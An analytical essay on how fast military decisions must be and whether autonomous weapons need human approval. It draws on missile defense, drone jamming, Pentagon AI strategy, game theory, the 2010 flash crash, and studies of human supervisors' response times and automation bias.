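Missile defense has the clearest imposed deadlines. The hypothetical ship's crew has 9.5 seconds to decide how to respond to the faster missile, and a tank crew facing a nearby grenade has no time to approve a defensive shot.

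But the same ship has about a minute to respond to the slower missile. A crew that lets the machine respond to both loses time in which a person could have checked the target. The argument from physics therefore supports automating the response to particular threats while an attack is likely, but not automating every weapon on the ship.

Defenders have more control over how quickly they must respond to small drones, because placing a sensor farther out can increase the warning time from 5 seconds to 50. Near a domestic airport, they may also prefer to wait, because a mistaken shot could hit an airliner, while waiting too long may only let a drone take pictures.

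Some of the delays that officials want to remove from drone defense are much longer. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces an announcement from the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. A new memo requires officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone systems as an operational risk. It covers safety reviews, radio frequencies and legal checks, and generally allows 10 days for a legal review. It doesn't change the rules for firing the weapons. A base that waits months for permission to install a system has a real problem, but speeding up permits doesn't require weapons that fire automatically.

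### More targets than people can judge

Suppose that each drone in a group finds a possible target every 10 minutes on average, and that an operator needs 30 seconds to judge one. With 20 drones, the operator would receive two targets a minute and would never get a break. The trouble starts earlier, because targets do not arrive at even intervals. In a standard queueing model, the average wait before the operator looks at a target is:

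average wait = decision time × b ÷ (1 − b)

Here b is the share of time the operator is busy. In the model, targets arrive at random and some decisions take much longer than others.

| Drones per operator | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 16 | 80% | 2 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 9.5 minutes |
| 20 | 100% | Keeps growing |

Going from 16 drones to 19 makes the average wait for the operator almost five times as long. Many of the targets will have moved by the time the operator gets to them, and the operator will feel pressure to approve each one more quickly.

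A machine can relieve this pressure without approving any attacks. If software correctly discarded two-thirds of the possible targets as false leads, one operator could handle three times as many drones without longer waits. The military could also train more operators. The argument from numbers is strongest when an enemy creates the overload, as in a saturation attack, and weaker when a military creates it by buying thousands of drones and training few operators.

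Cheap drones make that choice tempting. Drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The estimate includes drones that a person steers all the way to the target, so it does not measure the effect of autonomy.

### When jamming cuts the link

In Ukraine, drones often lose contact with their pilots near the target, where jamming is heavy. A pilot normally steers a mass-produced drone through its camera. When jamming interferes, onboard software predicts the target's path and finishes the attack by itself, according to Sam White of the US Army War College (2026).

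The operator in this case has enough time to decide but no longer receives images from the drone and cannot communicate a decision to it. A drone that locks on from 2 kilometers away and flies at 20 meters per second takes 100 seconds to arrive.

An invented example shows why armies want the software. Suppose jamming cuts the link to 60 of 100 attacking drones. If those 60 all miss and the other 40 all hit their targets, the army gets 40 hits. Software that completes three-quarters of the jammed attacks raises the total to 85. If it also switches to the wrong vehicle in 5 percent of the jammed attacks, it causes three wrong attacks.

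How much a drone's software decides depends on when the drone loses its link to the pilot. If the pilot has already chosen a truck and the software only follows it, the drone works much like a homing missile. If the link fails before the drone arrives and the software picks one of several vehicles as its target, the drone is an autonomous weapon system under the US definition. Jamming makes both capabilities useful, but in the second case no person has judged the particular target.

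Both armies also fly drones that stay connected to their pilots through a thin trailing fiber-optic cable, which carries video and commands and is immune to radio jamming. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but the pilot can steer and call off the attack until the last moment.

### Target lists in the Iran war

American forces probably had looser deadlines when they used AI in the 2026 war with Iran. Anthropic, an American AI company, provides tools on the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran, according to a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV. The report does not describe how the forces used those tools to choose targets or how long people spent checking the results.

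A later system better shows the speed the Pentagon wants. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes software agents that continuously scan intelligence and give commanders options "within seconds". The department adds that the system does not select or strike targets by itself. The software takes seconds, but commanders may have much longer to decide. For example, the intelligence about a headquarters may be days old, and the headquarters will usually still be there after the commander has spent an hour checking that intelligence.

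Suppose staff need six hours to find and prepare a target and another 30 minutes to review it. If software cuts the first step to 10 seconds, the whole process falls from six and a half hours to about half an hour. The review still takes 30 minutes, but its share of the total time rises from about 8 percent to nearly 100 percent, so it can look like the bottleneck.

Faster preparation can also produce more targets than reviewers can handle. At 30 minutes each, 1,000 targets a day would take 500 hours of review, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Five people working the same shifts would have 2.4 minutes per target. The commander can hire more reviewers, strike fewer targets or accept weaker checks. When the targets are fixed buildings, the enemy does not force that choice.

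Failing to check a target properly can lead to many civilian deaths. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon was investigating a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in the Iranian city of Minab. Bloomberg did not report that AI chose the target, so the strike is not evidence that an AI target list failed, but it shows why someone might want another hour to check a building. Several targeting experts hope software will help with such checks, for example by comparing a target with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review.

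Other targets on the same list may leave less time to decide. A mobile missile launcher can drive away minutes after firing or prepare to fire again. If it is about to launch at a city, the expected launch time largely sets the deadline for striking it. A single time limit for approving strikes on the whole list would be too slow for some targets or needlessly fast for others.

### Boyd's claim about tempo

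The argument that the faster side wins draws heavily on John Boyd. In his account, each of the faster side's actions changes the situation, so the slower side keeps responding to circumstances that no longer exist. If one side completes its cycle in 4 minutes and the other in 10, the faster side acts twice before the slower side acts once. The slower side's plan may suit the situation 10 minutes earlier but be useless by the time it is ready.

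The benefit of a faster decision depends on how long the rest of the cycle takes. If aircraft need 30 minutes to reach a target, cutting the decision from 4 minutes to 2 seconds shortens the cycle by only about 12 percent. In a dogfight, an aircraft can respond within seconds of the pilot's decision, so a faster decision helps much more.

Boyd's critics think his idea works for fights like that and little else. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, reports their complaint that the loop offers little help with civil wars or nuclear standoffs and is too vague to test. Its defenders reply that Boyd meant it as an analogy for how people adapt. In a passage Johnson quotes, Boyd explains that higher levels of command have longer cycles, and that the faster rhythm below has to fit within the slower one above for the force to hold together.

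Johnson's own objection concerns orientation, the step in which people draw on experience and culture to make sense of what they see. A learning program relies instead on patterns in past data. Johnson argues that this works badly in war, because opponents try to change the rules and some situations have no close precedent. He also doubts that militaries can safely confine AI to small tactical decisions. A decision that seems small, such as having a drone boat sink a patrol vessel, can cause a crisis between two governments.

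He points to mission command as another way to act faster. Senior officers explain the aim and let junior leaders decide how to achieve it, so the junior leaders don't have to wait for orders. This speeds up the loop and keeps human judgment in it, but it cannot help a tank crew facing a grenade.

Johnson is most convincing about decisions such as when to escalate and when to stop. He argues from theory and examples, and does not test commanders who have AI tools against commanders who don't. He also accepts that automation generally helps when the information is good and the judgment is fairly predictable. Many missile interceptions over an empty sea meet those conditions.

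White worries instead about a gradual change in which software first combines observing and orienting into recognition, then predicts what will happen, and finally triggers an action when its confidence passes a preset level. At that point Boyd's loop has become a straight line from prediction to action, and the person's job is to set the conditions beforehand. White warns that such a system no longer corrects itself as a loop would, and that an enemy could feed it false signals to provoke a predictable response.

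His examples include Phalanx, which corrects its own aim. But that feedback does not show whether the target is hostile. If the gun is firing at a friendly jet, it will correct its aim until it hits the jet. Making the gun faster or more accurate would not correct a mistake about the target's identity.

White expects militaries to field these systems anyway and recommends ways to limit them. Commanders should demand near-certainty before a machine acts in a tense standoff, he argues, and accept less in fast defensive fighting. A short calculation supports this. Let p be the probability that an object is hostile, L the harm if a hostile object gets through, and W the harm from destroying a harmless one. If a shot always works and a hostile object always hits when nobody shoots, firing causes less expected harm when:

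p > W ÷ (W + L)

If destroying a harmless aircraft and letting a missile through are equally bad, the system should fire when it is more than 50 percent confident that the target is a missile. If destroying a harmless aircraft is nine times as bad, perhaps because it could start a war, the threshold rises to 90 percent. If letting a missile through is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20 percent. The confidence score must also be accurate, since a program that reports 95 percent confidence but is right 60 percent of the time would exceed the 90 percent threshold when it should not.

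Supporters of automation can reply to Johnson and White that a side has to survive to use its judgment. This is a good reply when an incoming attack imposes the deadline, because careful thought doesn't help a ship's crew if the missile hits before they act. It is a weaker reply when a force is working through a list of buildings to strike, because taking another half hour to check a building will rarely lead to the force being destroyed.

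Delays can still add up over a campaign. A side that destroys an enemy's missile launchers in a day will face fewer missiles than one that takes a week. Fast attacks can therefore relieve the pressure on defending crews, which is a reason to value speed even when nothing forces a quick decision. But the attacks have to hit the launchers to bring this benefit, and a side that chooses targets hastily may waste weapons on the wrong ones.

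### What American officials mean by speed

The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 relies heavily on the idea of a race. The Department of War (2026) writes that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people intend. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth also said "Speed wins; speed dominates" when he introduced the team responsible for the work, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

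Most of this speed concerns how soon the military adopts new technology. The strategy sets a goal of deploying the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release and lists testing and certification as possible "blockers" to rapid fielding. It also calls for measuring operational cycle times, but it contains no argument that a particular threat leaves too little time for a person to decide. A military could update its software every month and still require a person to approve every strike.

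Fast adoption can affect engagements indirectly, by leaving less time for testing. To be 95 percent confident that a program attacks fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless aircraft, testers need about 30,000 realistic trials with no such mistakes. Finishing in 30 days would require about 1,000 trials a day. The 30-day goal applies to general AI models, and a weapon would go through its own reviews, but a similar deadline for the weapon would require the same pace of testing.

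The US military's revised joint targeting doctrine, part of the official guidance on how American forces work together, took effect in April 2026 without a public announcement. According to NDTV, a new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human starts an action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That is a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The chapter also warns that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

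The word "may" leaves the decision open. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and acknowledges serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The statement and the doctrine can both be accurate, because the official described current practice and the chapter discusses the future. But the statement cannot apply to every weapon, since Phalanx can select a target and fire without approval. The official may not have counted Phalanx's fixed rules as AI.

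The two reasons in the doctrine would also lead to different policies. If the reason is the speed of a threat, the military needs autonomy only against threats that fast. But a rival's progress could require autonomy wherever the rival uses it, including in attacks that leave plenty of time to decide.

The main reason given for the planned Autonomous Warfare Command is the need to adapt, rather than the speed of engagements. In his speech announcing it on 30 September 2026, Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that maximizes "the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He wanted to bring operators, engineers and companies together to improve equipment quickly and buy it in large numbers. Such adaptation takes days or months, so it does not depend on removing a person from an engagement that lasts seconds.

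By December the command had an approved mission and a timetable. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its planners intend to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and aim for an initial capability by 1 October 2027. The mission is to build affordable uncrewed systems in large numbers and win "the cost exchange", which means spending less on a weapon than the enemy spends to stop it. In October, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described the command as still a concept. The president can create it under existing law, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and some of the spending powers Hegseth wants may need legislation.

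The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants $54.6 billion in 2027 for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which manages drone development. That is about 240 times the $226 million for 2026. If Congress provides the money, the military may soon have far more drones than people to direct them one at a time, so its own purchases would strengthen the case for automation.

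Johnson cites writers in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's official newspaper, who also argue that AI will automate the OODA loop for commanding autonomous weapons and lead machines to replace more human observation and judgment. The same writers stress training and the connection between people and machines. A newspaper article is weak evidence of what Chinese forces allow a weapon to do, but American planners who read it could easily take it as a reason to hurry.

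### The rivalry as a game

Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to keep human review of their weapons' targets. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3. If both drop it, each gets 1, because neither gains an advantage and both have lost a safeguard. If only one drops it, that country gets 4 and the other gets 0. The table lists country A's payoff first.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
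|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A drops review | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by dropping review whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps review, and 1 instead of 0 if B drops it. B is in the same position, so both drop review and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to keep review would not help by itself, because each side would gain by breaking it.

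Now suppose that accidents, such as weapons hitting the country's own aircraft or starting an unwanted fight, cut the payoff for dropping review alone from 4 to 2. If B keeps review, A now prefers to keep it too and get 3. If B drops review, A still prefers to drop it. There are therefore two stable outcomes, in which both countries keep review or both drop it.

Which outcome the two countries reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks there is a probability q that B will keep review, keeping it gives A an average of 3q, and dropping it gives 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Keeping review is better for A when q is more than one half. Two countries that would both prefer to keep review could still drop it because each suspected the other would.

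This result assumes that the payoff of 1 for both dropping review already allows for accidents. If accidents also cut that payoff by 2, it would fall to −1. Each side would then do better by keeping review whatever the other did, and the race would end. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much harm accidents do and who suffers it. A country that shoots down its own jets suffers the loss itself, but it might disregard much of the harm when it kills foreign civilians.

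Restraint can also last in the original game if the countries play it year after year. Suppose each side keeps review until it discovers that the other has dropped it, and then drops it for good. If there is a 70 percent chance each year that the rivalry will continue, cheating leaves a country worse off than restraint when the other side discovers it within three years, but better off when discovery takes four. Inspectors can count missiles, but switching from requiring approval to firing automatically may take only a change to a software setting, which is much easier to hide.

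No single version of the game fits the evidence in every case. Missile defense hardly fits the game, because an agreement to keep human review would not slow down a missile already in flight. Choosing targets for an attack fits better, and the version in which accidents do serious harm seems more plausible there. Machines still make identification mistakes, as with the detectors that scored poorly on unfamiliar military footage, and dropping human review may save little time once software has done the preparation.

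The Pentagon's own statements also fit that version somewhat better. If dropping review were always the best choice, the department would have little reason to insist that it keeps a human in the loop. But it might keep one only because current AI is not good enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, a position that led to a dispute between his company and the Pentagon. If the technology improves and accidents become rarer, a country could again gain more by dropping review while others keep it, and the countries would be back in the prisoner's dilemma.

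The doctrine's concern about adversaries' AI suggests that American planners are unsure whether rivals will keep human review. In the version of the game where accidents do serious harm, that doubt could be enough to make the planners drop it. Reliable information about what the other side does could therefore keep both sides from dropping review in that version, though it would not change either side's choice in a single round of the original game.

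### How two fast systems can escalate

Accidents become more dangerous when one machine's mistake sets off another machine. For example, two hostile fleets might be close together during a crisis when one ship's automatic defense mistakes a flock of birds for a missile and launches an interceptor. The other fleet's software detects the launch and fires at that ship, as its rules require. The first fleet now faces real missiles, and its systems fire back at their source. Every system has followed its instructions, and the commanders are still trying to find out why the first ship fired.

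Whether such an exchange grows depends on how strongly each side responds. If every response is 1.2 times as strong as the one before, the tenth is about six times as strong as the original action. If every response is 0.8 times as strong, the tenth has about 11% of the original strength, and the exchange dies out. Faster responses leave people less time to step in, even if the strength of each response stays the same. Ten responses take 10 hours at one an hour, but 20 seconds at one every two seconds.

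Small daily risks of a mistaken launch also add up. If each fleet's system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching by mistake each day, the chance that at least one of the two does so within a year is about 52 percent. If people catch nine out of ten of those mistakes in time, the chance falls to about 7 percent. These rates are invented, and many mistaken launches would not lead to a war.

Writers on this danger often compare it with the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a common view that AI will bring "flash wars", and White uses the crash to explain how such a war could happen. He blames the crash on competing high-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell in tiny fractions of a second, though the official account begins with a single large order.

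Share prices were already falling on May 6 when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company's program began selling 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first, then began selling them. Their selling added to the volume, so the program sold faster.

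Under the 9 percent rule, each sale by the program would lead to ever more selling if the contract changed hands often enough to add more than about 11 contracts to the volume. If it added 12, the program would respond by selling 1.08 more, and the effect would grow. If it added 5, the program would sell only 0.45 more, and the effect would fade. This estimate leaves out the effect of other traders' orders, but it shows that a program can be stable in a quiet market and unstable when other machines trade the same contracts back and forth.

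At the worst point of the flash crash, fast traders passed more than 27,000 contracts around in about 14 seconds, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The official report by the SEC and CFTC, which regulate US securities and futures, found that the main share indices, already down more than 4 percent, fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly.

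An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Selling eased, buyers returned and prices steadied. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter and change orders, though it has an interest in praising its own safeguard. The original program kept selling for almost six more minutes while the market rose, so its selling alone was not enough to keep prices falling. Several market participants quoted in Euromoney's *Securities trading* dispute that the fund's order caused the crash.

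The crash is good evidence that machines following simple rules can produce a result nobody intended, faster than people can work out what is happening. It is much weaker evidence about war. An exchange can stop every trader at once, and no authority can do that to two hostile fleets. Exchanges can also cancel some mistaken trades. On the other hand, missiles take time to fly and ships carry a limited number of them, so fleets cannot attack and respond thousands of times a second.

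The five-second pause also shows that the brake can be automatic rather than human. White recommends automatic "circuit-breakers" for military networks and systems that default to restraint when they are uncertain. Each side would have to install its own circuit-breakers and accept that it might lose a ship because of a pause during a real attack.

Researchers have also studied this kind of escalation in a wargame, and the American research organization RAND published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Human players decided how much autonomy to give their forces in a conflict involving AI and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to see how machine decisions might affect deterrence (persuading an opponent not to attack) and whether they might escalate conventional conflicts.

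The players used different autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment to the fight. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to unintended escalation. The RAND team also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wanted to de-escalate. A setting that makes a threat more believable may therefore also make it harder to back away.

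A wargame can show that people might behave this way, but not how often they would in a real crisis. The players knew that nobody would die, and the machines did what the game's designers thought future machines would do. RAND calls the work exploratory, but it is still useful here because it suggests a reason to choose autonomy other than the risk of missing a deadline.

Rushed decisions are more dangerous when nuclear weapons are involved, but a country can reduce its need for speed by making sure some of its weapons would survive a first strike. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists the speed of AI-enabled warfare among several dangers and argues that the effect of AI on stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country that fears losing all its missiles in a first strike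 has minutes after a warning to decide whether to launch them, while one with submarines that would survive can wait to find out whether the warning was real and respond hours later.

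## Supervising a machine that acts in seconds

A crew that has switched a gun to automatic may have only seconds to find out whether it is firing at the right target, whereas a government may be able to wait hours before retaliating. How much a supervisor can do in those seconds depends partly on what happens if they do nothing.

### Approving and vetoing

A human in the loop has to approve each attack, while a human on the loop can only veto one. Cowen and Williams call approval "management by consent" and vetoing "management by exception". Except when almost no time is left, they prefer consent because it keeps the operator involved.

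A machine might mistake an airliner for a missile, and its supervisor might still be studying the display when time runs out. The airliner survives if the weapon needs approval to fire, but not if it fires unless the supervisor vetoes the attack. If the target is a real missile, waiting for approval leaves a ship undefended, while an automatic shot might save it.

A person can approve an attack without thinking about the target. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey ranks forms of control from full deliberation by a commander down to a weapon that selects and attacks targets alone. He rejects giving a person a short time to veto an attack. He also rejects having a computer propose a single target for approval, because people tend to accept what it proposes. He could accept having a person choose from several suggested targets, provided the person has time to consider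 whether each is legitimate.

### The steps of a veto

To stop a wrong attack, a supervisor has to notice the engagement, understand the situation, judge that the machine is wrong, and press the stop control before the point of no recall. In Sharkey's example, a man firing a rifle may look hostile until an observer looks around and sees that the man is shooting at a wolf that is hunting his goats. A supervisor who sees only the man and the rifle has noticed the engagement but misunderstood the situation.

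Suppose a supervisor notices 90 percent of a machine's wrong attacks, understands the situation in 80 percent of those cases, and judges the machine wrong in 83 percent of the cases they understand. The supervisor then recognizes about 60 percent of the machine's errors (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.83). Noticing every wrong attack would raise that only to about 66 percent.

The supervisor also has to be quick enough. Suppose that when they recognize an error, they take a median of 4 seconds from the start of the engagement to press the stop control. Suppose also that these times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then about one response in 20 takes more than 9 seconds. Human response times often have roughly this kind of distribution, with a few much slower than the rest.

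For a window of w seconds before the point of no recall, the share of wrong attacks that the supervisor stops is:

share stopped = 0.6 × Φ(ln(w/4) ÷ 0.5)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With 5 seconds, the number in the outer brackets is about 0.45, and 67 percent of the curve lies below it. The supervisor therefore stops 0.6 × 67 percent, or about 40 percent, of wrong attacks.

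The table compares this with a rule that the weapon may fire only if the same supervisor approves in time. The comparison assumes that the supervisor takes just as long to approve a correct attack and never rejects one.

| Window | Wrong attacks stopped by veto | Wrong attacks stopped by requiring approval | Correct attacks lost by requiring approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 17% | 89% | 72% |
| 5 s | 40% | 73% | 33% |
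| 10 s | 58% | 61% | 3% |
| 20 s | 60% | 60% | Under 1% |

Giving the supervisor 5 seconds instead of 3 to veto an attack more than doubles the share of wrong attacks stopped. Extending the time from 10 seconds to 20 adds only about two percentage points, because the supervisor does not recognize the remaining 40 percent of errors however long they have. Real supervisors might recognize more errors with more time, in which case the benefit of extra seconds would level off more gradually.

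Requiring approval stops 89 percent of wrong attacks in a 3-second window, mainly because the supervisor usually runs out of time. It also stops most correct attacks for the same reason. With 10 seconds, the two rules stop almost the same share of wrong attacks. Requiring approval then stops few correct attacks, and the weapon does not fire if the supervisor collapses or the display fails.

### Staying alert between engagements

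The hypothetical supervisor is ready at the screen when each engagement begins, but on a real watch hours may pass between engagements. Cowen and Williams list long periods of stable operation, monotony, fatigue and boredom among the causes of complacency, although they offer no measurements.

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this problem for Britain's Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were searching for submarines. He asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and report when it occasionally moved two steps at once. During two-hour sessions, they missed about one in six double steps in the first half hour and about one in four after that. If the hypothetical supervisor's chance of noticing an engagement fell from 90 to 75 percent, they would recognize about half of the machine's errors instead of 60 percent.

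People watching a reliable weapon wait much longer for something to go wrong than Mackworth's participants did. If a machine chooses the wrong target once in 1,000 engagements, and a crew has ten engagements a day, it will make a mistake about once every 100 days. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

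A more accurate machine can be safer overall even if its supervisor stops a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a machine's errors fall from 1 in 100 attacks to 1 in 1,000, and the supervisor becomes so trusting that they stop only 20 percent of errors instead of 60. In 100,000 attacks, the number of mistaken attacks that go ahead falls from 400 to 80.

Automation can also make a problem harder to notice by compensating for it. Cowen and Williams describe an uncrewed boat with seaweed around its propeller. The boat uses more engine power to hold its position, so it seems fine until the engine reaches its limit. They want the system to warn the operator while it can still compensate. A weapon's display could similarly show how many radar updates a track has missed, before the system drops the track.

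### Grasping the scene and taking over

An alarm can direct a supervisor's eyes to the screen, but understanding what is on it takes longer. Most measurements of that time come from research on self-driving cars that sometimes hand control back to the driver.

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 licensed drivers animated clips of a three-lane road, seen from the driver's seat. Each clip lasted between 1 and 20 seconds and included four or six other cars. After each clip, the participants rebuilt the scene by placing cars on an overhead view and marking each one as slower than their own car, faster, or the same speed.

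After 3 seconds of viewing, more time did not clearly improve how well people placed cars from side to side. Their count of the cars leveled off at about 7 seconds and their overall placement at about 12, but their speed judgments were still improving at 20. Lu and colleagues explain that people need to find the cars before they can track how each one moves.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* bases its proposed five-second minimum before many attacks partly on driving research. The group's 7-second figure for taking in a changing scene matches how quickly people in Lu's experiment counted the cars, but not how quickly they judged speeds. A radar display gives speeds as numbers, which should help a crew, but the crew still has to notice when an object's speed or altitude changes and work out why.

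The participants' sense of whether they had enough time was also a poor guide to their accuracy. Those who said a clip had been long enough did not rebuild the scene significantly more accurately than the others, although with about 30 people in that comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a weak relationship. It also tested mainly perception, since participants did not have to decide what to do.

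Another simulator study, *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, had drivers resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard might appear. According to Lu and colleagues, the drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as people who had been driving all along.

People often act before they could have built up that much understanding. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. On average, drivers took 2.72 seconds to brake, steer or press a button after a warning or a critical event. The averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

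Drivers generally took longer to take over when they had more time, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that they used the extra time to check their surroundings and adjust their position. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang et al., 2025) associates longer time budgets with better takeovers. A quick response may therefore mean only that the driver skipped some checks. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) cautions that the 129-study analysis did not measure takeover quality and that its averages can hide drivers who took much longer.

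These times come from driving, and could be too short or too long for supervising a weapon. In 486 of the 520 conditions that Zhang and colleagues analyzed, the car told the driver to take over. A weapon that has misidentified its target usually gives no such warning, because its software has not detected the mistake. In studies that compared the two cases, drivers who got no request took about 0.6 seconds longer, even though they could usually see that something was wrong on the road. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs* also lists "silent failures", in which the automation fails without an alert, among the influences on takeover time.

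However, many of the drivers were reading, typing or watching a video when they had to respond. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds on average, a delay that a trained crew at their consoles should not have. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. This research makes the invented supervisor's median of 4 seconds plausible, but few of the drivers had to work out for themselves that the machine was wrong.

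### Judging that the machine is wrong

In an experiment on supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight, Cummings tested whether people would catch a computer's mistakes. According to Sharkey, operators were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong and they only had to approve or reject it. Sharkey does not give the sample size or effect size, so his account shows only that a bias toward accepting the computer's recommendation occurred.

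*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger online experiment, in which 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries decided whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. The participants learned to check the shape of the wings and tail, then completed five practice rounds and ten test rounds. In each test round, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify the aircraft. They then usually received advice, right or wrong at random, from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could change their answer.

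Horowitz and Kahn found that people's willingness to change their answer after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI and how much they had used it. People with the least background switched about 20 percent of the time, those with a moderate background about 25 percent, and those with the most 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do.

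A switch is not necessarily a mistake, however, because these rates include people who accepted correct advice. Participants had also identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly on average, barely better than guessing, so it could be sensible for them to take advice.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's answer. When that answer was wrong, the estimated chance of following it, based on a statistical model, was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's credentials. They switched answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser had been extensively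 tested and 4.6 percent when it was still being tested.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in roughly 45 percent of rounds. This figure is hard to interpret because it seems to count rounds in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the advice, and keeping an answer in those rounds does not show distrust of AI. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 percent of them, or about 519 rounds. The analysis includes 516, nearly all of them.

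Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. In their first experiment, 135 people played a drone operator. They saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. A humanlike robot gave a random opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

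When the robot disagreed, the participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases. Their accuracy in those cases was 53.8 percent, compared with 72.1 percent for their first answers overall. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. They had unlimited time to think, so a deadline cannot explain the result.

The two experiments' results probably differed partly because the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol. Those who deferred to the robot had also been less confident at the start, at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. A supervisor who can look at independent evidence, such as a camera image, may therefore be better at rejecting a wrong recommendation than one who sees only the machine's label.

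People trust machines more in some roles than in others. In a military field study, *Robots in the moral loop*, participants who received ethical advice from a robot often doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none wrote that they followed the advice blindly. But these were self-reports, and people may not notice how much advice has influenced them. They might also doubt a machine's moral judgment but trust it to identify an aircraft.

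None of these experiments measures how often a trained crew would stop a wrong attack. Horowitz and Kahn, for instance, limited the time for the first identification and then let people consider advice that was often wrong. A crew would have to disagree with a machine that was usually right and was already attacking. The crew would also have training, colleagues who could object, and a strong reason not to kill the wrong people.

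The West Point experiment also could not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine has raised no alert. A supervisor with a veto is vulnerable to these errors because doing nothing lets the attack continue.

### When supervision becomes a formality

Americans for Responsible Innovation illustrates the worry with a fictional officer on a destroyer. The targeting software gives a confidence score of 94 percent that it has found an attack boat. The officer has time to read the score, but not to check whether the radio signal the software linked to the boat came from it. She approves the attack, and the system records her approval. The group describes this as a human in the loop "in name only".

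The invented figures support this criticism for very short windows. A supervisor with 3 seconds to veto stops 17 percent of wrong attacks, while the same person with 10 seconds stops more than half. Whether supervision of a particular weapon is a formality depends on how much time the supervisor has and whether they can recognize an error.

In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli treats the delay in reviewing an action as a problem of command. He argues that if a machine finishes an action before its supervisor can intervene, the action was in practice "taken without authority". The commander is responsible for the result without having made the decision. An enemy who knows how slow the review is can also plan around it.

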